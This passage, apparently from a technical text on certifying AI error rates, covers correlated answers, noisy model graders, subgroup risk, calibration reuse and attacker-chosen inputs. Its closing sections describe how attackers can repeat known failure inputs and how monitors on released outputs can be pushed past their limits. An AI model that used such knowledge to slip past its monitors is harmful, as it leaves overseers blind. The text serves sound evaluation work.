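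The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends for safety tests built from families of similar prompts. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average loss grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each answer is correlated with m − 1 others. Lee and colleagues had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, so the factor is 1 + 3.74 × 0.45, or about 2.68. Dividing 2,331 by this gives an effective sample size of about 870. If ρ were 1, it would be 492, the number of problems.

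The correction can be much larger when groups are big. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions provided only as much information as about 812 to 1,300 independent examples for setting a threshold on a stand-in for the original score.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how the correlation affects their upper bounds on selective risk. In their more cautious version, they divide both the number of released answers and the number of errors by the average number of released answers per problem. These are nominal 95% bounds for three of the rules they compared:

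| Rule for releasing an answer | Released | Wrong | Problems | Bound if answers are independent | Bound counting problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh solutions all agree | 1,665 | 3 | 341 | 0.47% | 1.20% |
| Fresh solutions vote until the result is clear | 1,857 | 10 | 390 | 0.91% | 1.64% |
| Trained reward model scores the answer highly | 1,724 | 16 | 418 | 1.41% | 2.14% |

All three rules meet a 1.5% limit if the answers are independent, but only the first does if the sample size is the number of problems rather than the number of answers. Counting problems assumes that the answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. With the measured correlation of 0.45, the bound for the voting rule would be about 1.3%, which is within the limit. This is approximate because the design effect corrects the variance but doesn't give an exact bound. In simulations by Lee and colleagues,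 a test based on counting problems accepted an unsafe rule at most 3.6% of the time at a nominal 5% level, but they offer no general proof.

If the questions are independent, the operator can get an exact guarantee by keeping one randomly chosen answer per question, or by averaging the losses for each question and applying a bound for graded losses to those averages. Averaging uses all the labels, but it weights every question equally, which may not match how often each one appears in use.

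The operator also has to decide whether to count failed prompts or failed responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published safety test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. The developer reported failures on 4 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, though, and the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

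### When the grader makes mistakes

Many calibration sets get their labels from another language model. If that model makes mistakes, the procedure certifies the error rate that the grader reports instead of the true one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, express the relationship as

reported error rate = F + (T − F) × true error rate,

where T is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, and F is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong.

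If a grader catches 70% of wrong answers and marks 1% of right ones as wrong, a true error rate of 10% appears as 7.9%. If the operator uses this grader to certify a reported rate of at most 10%, the true rate can be as high as 13%. More calibration data doesn't help, because the bound converges on the reported rate. Mistakes in the other direction make certification harder. A grader that marks 5% of right answers as wrong would give a perfect model a reported error rate of 5%.

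Small grading errors matter most at strict tolerances. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as right if any stored label or a direct comparison with the reference answer marked it right. This avoids penalising answers for their format, but it can also count wrong answers as right. If their labels missed one wrong answer in five, a certified error limit of 1.5% would really be about 1.9%.

To correct for the grader's errors, Feng and colleagues estimate T and F from a small human-labelled set, then use the formula to convert the tolerance into a limit on the reported rate. They add a margin for the uncertainty in the estimates. With the grader above, suppose the operator has 500 human-labelled answers, 50 of them wrong, and 10,000 answers that only the grader has labelled. For a 10% tolerance and a delta of 0.10, the reported rate must be below about 6.85%, which corresponds to a true rate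 of 8.5%. The exact binomial test on the 500 human labels alone would allow 8.0%.

So the 10,000 extra labels raise the allowed error rate by only half a percentage point. About 89% of the variance behind the margin comes from estimating T and F, so more human labels would help much more than further grading by the model.

Feng and colleagues' theorem includes an extra error term that disappears only as the samples grow, although they describe their error control as valid in finite samples. They acknowledge that the method relies on normal approximations, which can be inaccurate for rare failures or very small human-labelled sets. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of data by maximum likelihood, but it estimates the failure rate, whereas certification requires an upper bound on it.

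The prediction-powered method of Einbinder and colleagues keeps its finite-sample guarantee however bad the grader is, but only if the human-labelled examples are a random sample from the same population and their labels are correct.

For selective risk, T and F must describe the released answers. A grader that shares the model's misconceptions may catch most wrong answers overall but miss the confident ones, which are the ones the system releases. Estimating T from all answers would then make the system look safer than it is.

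### Errors concentrated in one group

Even with perfect data, a limit on average risk can allow a high error rate in a small group. If a group receives a share g of the released answers, its error rate can be as high as alpha divided by g. With alpha at 10%, the error rate can reach 20% for a group that receives half of the answers and 40% for one that receives a quarter. The uneven error rates across Zhou and Wang's image generators are a real example.

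An operator who can identify each user's group can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. The model then answers fewer questions from a difficult group without answering fewer from the others. For the guarantee to hold for all groups at once, delta must be divided among them. With ten groups and alpha and delta both at 0.10, each group is tested at level 0.01 and needs at least 44 released answers, even if none is wrong. A group that accounts for 3% of 1,000 calibration questions has only about 30 questions, which is too few.

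The operator can label extra questions from small groups, because each group's test uses only that group's data. If a test of the overall risk uses the same labels, it needs weights to restore the original mix of groups. The guarantee does not cover groups that nobody defined.

### Using the calibration set again

Each calibration has its own chance of failure. An operator who recalibrates every month on fresh questions, with delta at 0.10 each time, could have up to a 72% chance of deploying at least one unsafe threshold during the year. To keep the chance for the whole year at 10%, the operator would have to use a delta of about 0.008 each month. In the running example, this lowers the number of wrong answers allowed per 1,000 questions from 87 to 77.

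Reusing the same questions is riskier. Suppose a system fails its test, and the operator rewrites the prompt and tests the new version on the same 1,000 questions. If the operator had written both prompts before seeing any results, testing each at half of delta would have been enough. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of correction when the same human labels are used both to choose a grader and to run the test.

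Dividing delta by the number of versions doesn't help if the operator wrote the new prompt after reading the errors. In an extreme case, the operator could paste the correct answers to all the calibration questions into the prompt. The new version would make no errors on those questions and pass at almost any level, while its error rate on other questions might not improve. Adding a few examples based on the observed mistakes has a similar but weaker effect. The simplest remedy is to improve the system using one labelled set and run the final test on a fresh one.

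An ordinary bound loses its guarantee if the operator recomputes it after every new label. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at all sample sizes at once, so the operator can update the threshold as labels arrive and still use a single delta. The guarantee also covers changes in the population when the weights are known, but it doesn't hold if the operator redesigns the system using the same labels.

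### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker chooses questions deliberately instead of drawing them at random. If the system confidently gives a wrong answer to one question in a thousand, an attacker who finds that question can ask it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. The certified average error rate can still hold for ordinary users. Reweighting can't cover this case, because the attacker can choose questions that weren't in the calibration data and change them at any time.

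Kotte proves a related limit on monitoring. If the system learns the loss only on outputs it releases, and the inputs can change in any way, then any procedure that claims to keep the risk of released outputs below a set level at all times, and sometimes releases one, can be made to exceed that level. Observing the loss on withheld outputs helps to detect a change, but an attacker can still cause errors before the monitor reacts.

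The operator can limit the damage to the average if attackers account for only a small share of released answers. If that share is at most q, and every answer to an attacker is wrong, the overall error rate is at most

(1 − q)α + q.

If the error rate on ordinary traffic is at most alpha = 10%, and attackers receive a share q = 5% of the released answers, all of them wrong, the overall error rate can reach 14.5%. To keep the overall rate within 10% when attackers receive 2% of the released answers, the operator would have to certify ordinary traffic at about 8.2%. This calculation needs a reliable upper limit on q, which is hard to get if attackers can create many accounts.

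An operator can also certify a system against one attack by applying that attack to every calibration question and counting the errors. If the attack procedure is fixed in advance, the error rate under attack is an ordinary risk and the usual bounds apply. The result covers only that attack on that population of questions, and an attacker who sees the deployed system can try a different attack.
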